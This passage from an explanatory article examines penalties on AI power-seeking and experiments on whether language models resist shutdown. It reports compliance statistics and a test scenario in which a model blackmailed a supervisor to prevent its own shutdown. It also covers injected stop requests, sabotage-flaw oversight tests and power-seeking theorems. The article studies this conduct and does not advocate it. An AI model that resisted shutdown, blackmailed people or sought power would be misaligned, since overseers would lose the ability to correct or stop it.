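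The earlier calculations assumed an agent that weighs its task reward against the penalty. In a trained model, λ only determines how strongly the training algorithm discourages each penalized action. The model might learn a general reluctance to gain power, or only to leave one particular switch alone. If it never disables a switch during training, the penalty for doing so never changes the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that negative feedback on the cases people notice could even end up rewarding discreet power-seeking, because seeking power often leads to useful results that earn reward.

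The choice of penalty would still matter because it determines which habits training discourages. If a model halted on request during training, a penalty on any change in power would make it less likely to obey the next request, while a penalty only on gains would not discourage it from obeying.

Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. It doesn't cover agents that plan by searching for high reward, as the gridworld planners did. It also doesn't imply that penalties fail to change behavior. *RLVP* (2026) describes training language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with penalties for breaking rules such as "read before you mutate". Agents rewarded only for outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules. With the penalties, violations fell almost to zero, success stayed high, and the agents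 took about as many actions as before. But a program can check rules like these at each step, which is much easier than measuring a change in power.

### Do current models resist shutdown?

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave thirteen models the kind of maths task that Google DeepMind later adapted. They counted a model as resisting if it answered more problems after it should have shut down. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to accept shutdown.

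A request to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers told it to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. According to *The Law of Stop*, models were consistently more likely to resist when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to comply from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

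The Google DeepMind team used a stricter measure that counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown overrides all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
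| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Under the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs each. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test, so small differences in wording matter.

These models are now at least a year old. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven newer ones. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from real developers' conversations with coding agents. The model could check a signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8% of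 the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer conversations.

The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without any way to verify the request. In a separate test, they hid requests to stop in files and query results that the agent read. A model should ignore these requests, because anyone could have put them there. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Kept going, request verifiable | Kept going, no verification | Stopped by a hidden request |
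|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 accepted every request it could verify and ignored almost a quarter of those it couldn't. A high rate in the middle column may therefore reflect caution about impostors as much as resistance to shutdown. Neither form of power penalty distinguishes between verified and unverified requests, since d doesn't depend on who sent the request.

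The low rates in the first column are encouraging, but the test is narrow. Biyani and colleagues blocked any commands the models proposed and scored a single decision, so agreeing to terminate didn't permanently shut anything down. They also note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Two other models rated how much the transcripts looked like an evaluation. The Terminal-Bench transcripts averaged 0.975, while the developer conversations averaged 0.788, close to the 0.807 for transcripts of real use.

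Thorstad describes an experiment, in connection with Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 (the safety report published with the model), in which the model did try to prevent its shutdown. It learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is much more serious resistance than finishing a maths problem, but the experiment shows only that the behavior can occur in a scenario designed to elicit it.

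### Unfinished work, unclear instructions or self-preservation?

The Google DeepMind team attributed the resistance in the maths test to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked for answers, the shutdown would prevent them, and the instructions didn't make clear whether answering or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning referred to a need to finish the task or save its progress. The reasoning also often included speculation that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The team thought a survival drive should have shown up most strongly when they told the model it would be wiped, yet compliance stayed at 100%. They didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but considered the test too sensitive to wording to measure one.

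A commenter on the investigation thought this missed the point. They argued that the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown helps with its goal, but for now gives priority to explicit instructions. They expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that anyone could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown because it would stop a particular task is different from having learned self-preservation in general, and that the experiment gave no evidence of general self-preservation.

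The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because in both the model resists for the sake of its task. Biyani and colleagues' results partly fit this. A separate model sorted the reasons non-compliant agents gave. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so doubts about the sender can't explain most of the non-compliance there. Survival isn't among the named reasons, but a leftover category covers 8% to 17% of cases, and stated reasons don't establish what caused the behavior.

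If the task is the main cause, switching from a symmetric penalty to a gains-only one wouldn't remove that cause. The robot vacuum likewise still had a reason to ignore its owner after the switch.

### What do the theorems on power-seeking show?

The case for penalizing power also rests on theory. Turner and co-authors proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) that in many environments, optimal behavior for most reward functions tends to lead to states with more power. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there, and each of the four outcomes gets a random reward from the same distribution. Shutdown is then the best outcome only a quarter of the time.

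In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this kind of result falls well short of showing that AI systems will disempower humanity. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help with many goals, because the agent can have several goals at once. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to cause a catastrophe.

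In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Krakovna and János Kramár that extends the argument to trained agents. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, whatever that function rewards in new situations. Thorstad replies that trained models generalize, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one before.

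Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defense. Responding to Thorstad's earlier criticism of the same theorems, he agrees that they depend on restrictive assumptions about rewards and environments. He replaces these with a more general model, in which an agent maximizes expected utility and its goals are drawn at random without favoring any outcome. Power is still useful for most goals in this model. But Tarsney proves that one often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals, so the result may predict little. He expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

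Tarsney's defense does not answer Thorstad's main point, because goals drawn at random are not the goals that developers train for. Measured rates of power-seeking in current models are also low. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports a rate of 1.82% across the models and conditions tested, as judged by a language model, and human reviewers disputed 11 of 51 flagged cases. Thorstad's doubts are less persuasive for the narrower problem of shutdown. He attributes the resistance in Palisade's study largely to Grok 4, which is accurate when the models have been told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

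### Has anyone penalized a language model's power?

No published experiment appears to penalize a language-model agent for changes in its own measured power, whether gains, losses or both. The closest match is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who borrowed the symmetric formula from attainable utility preservation and replaced attainable utilities with scores from weaker models acting as overseers:

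score = usefulness − λ · (sum of |overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the baseline|)

In the researchers' coding test, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, with a secret instruction to insert a security flaw in half of the most thorough patches. The baseline was the patch written with the least effort. Text-based games have no action for doing nothing, so there the researchers used the action that broke the fewest ethical rules as the baseline.

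They also adjusted λ after each patch. With a target of 5% flawed patches, λ rises by 0.285 after a flawed patch and falls by 0.015 after a safe one, so it has no net change when one patch in twenty is flawed. The method met this target and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always using the baseline solved 12%, and always using the most thorough patch solved 29% but let through flawed patches 55% of the time.

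This design avoids Turner's objection about reward because the model doesn't have to learn from the penalty. A separate program applies it when choosing among the patches. But the penalty uses an absolute value, so the program penalizes a patch that overseers find less suspicious than the baseline as much as one they find more suspicious by the same amount. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that controlling a long-run failure rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. An agent that escapes shutdown once may not give its operators a chance to raise λ.

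Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried to reduce power-seeking in reinforcement learning agents that play text-based games. They used classifiers to flag actions that increased things like money or social influence, then shifted the agents' choices away from those actions. When the classifiers and the original agent had equal weight, the agents' power score fell from 164 to 96, on a scale where a random player scores 100. Their game points fell from 29.7 to 15.6. This method is closer to penalizing only gains in power than to penalizing any change in it, but the researchers didn't compare the two penalties or test shutdown.

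*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a way to estimate how much control a language model agent has over its future, as a stand-in for its capability. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes training a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment by writing the predictable parts of a program and leaving the important decisions to the user. Neither method penalizes the AI's own power. Rewarding human power also doesn't guarantee that people can switch the system off. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests that an agent with this goal would generally accept correction but might sometimes refuse to be paused if staying on would give people more power overall.
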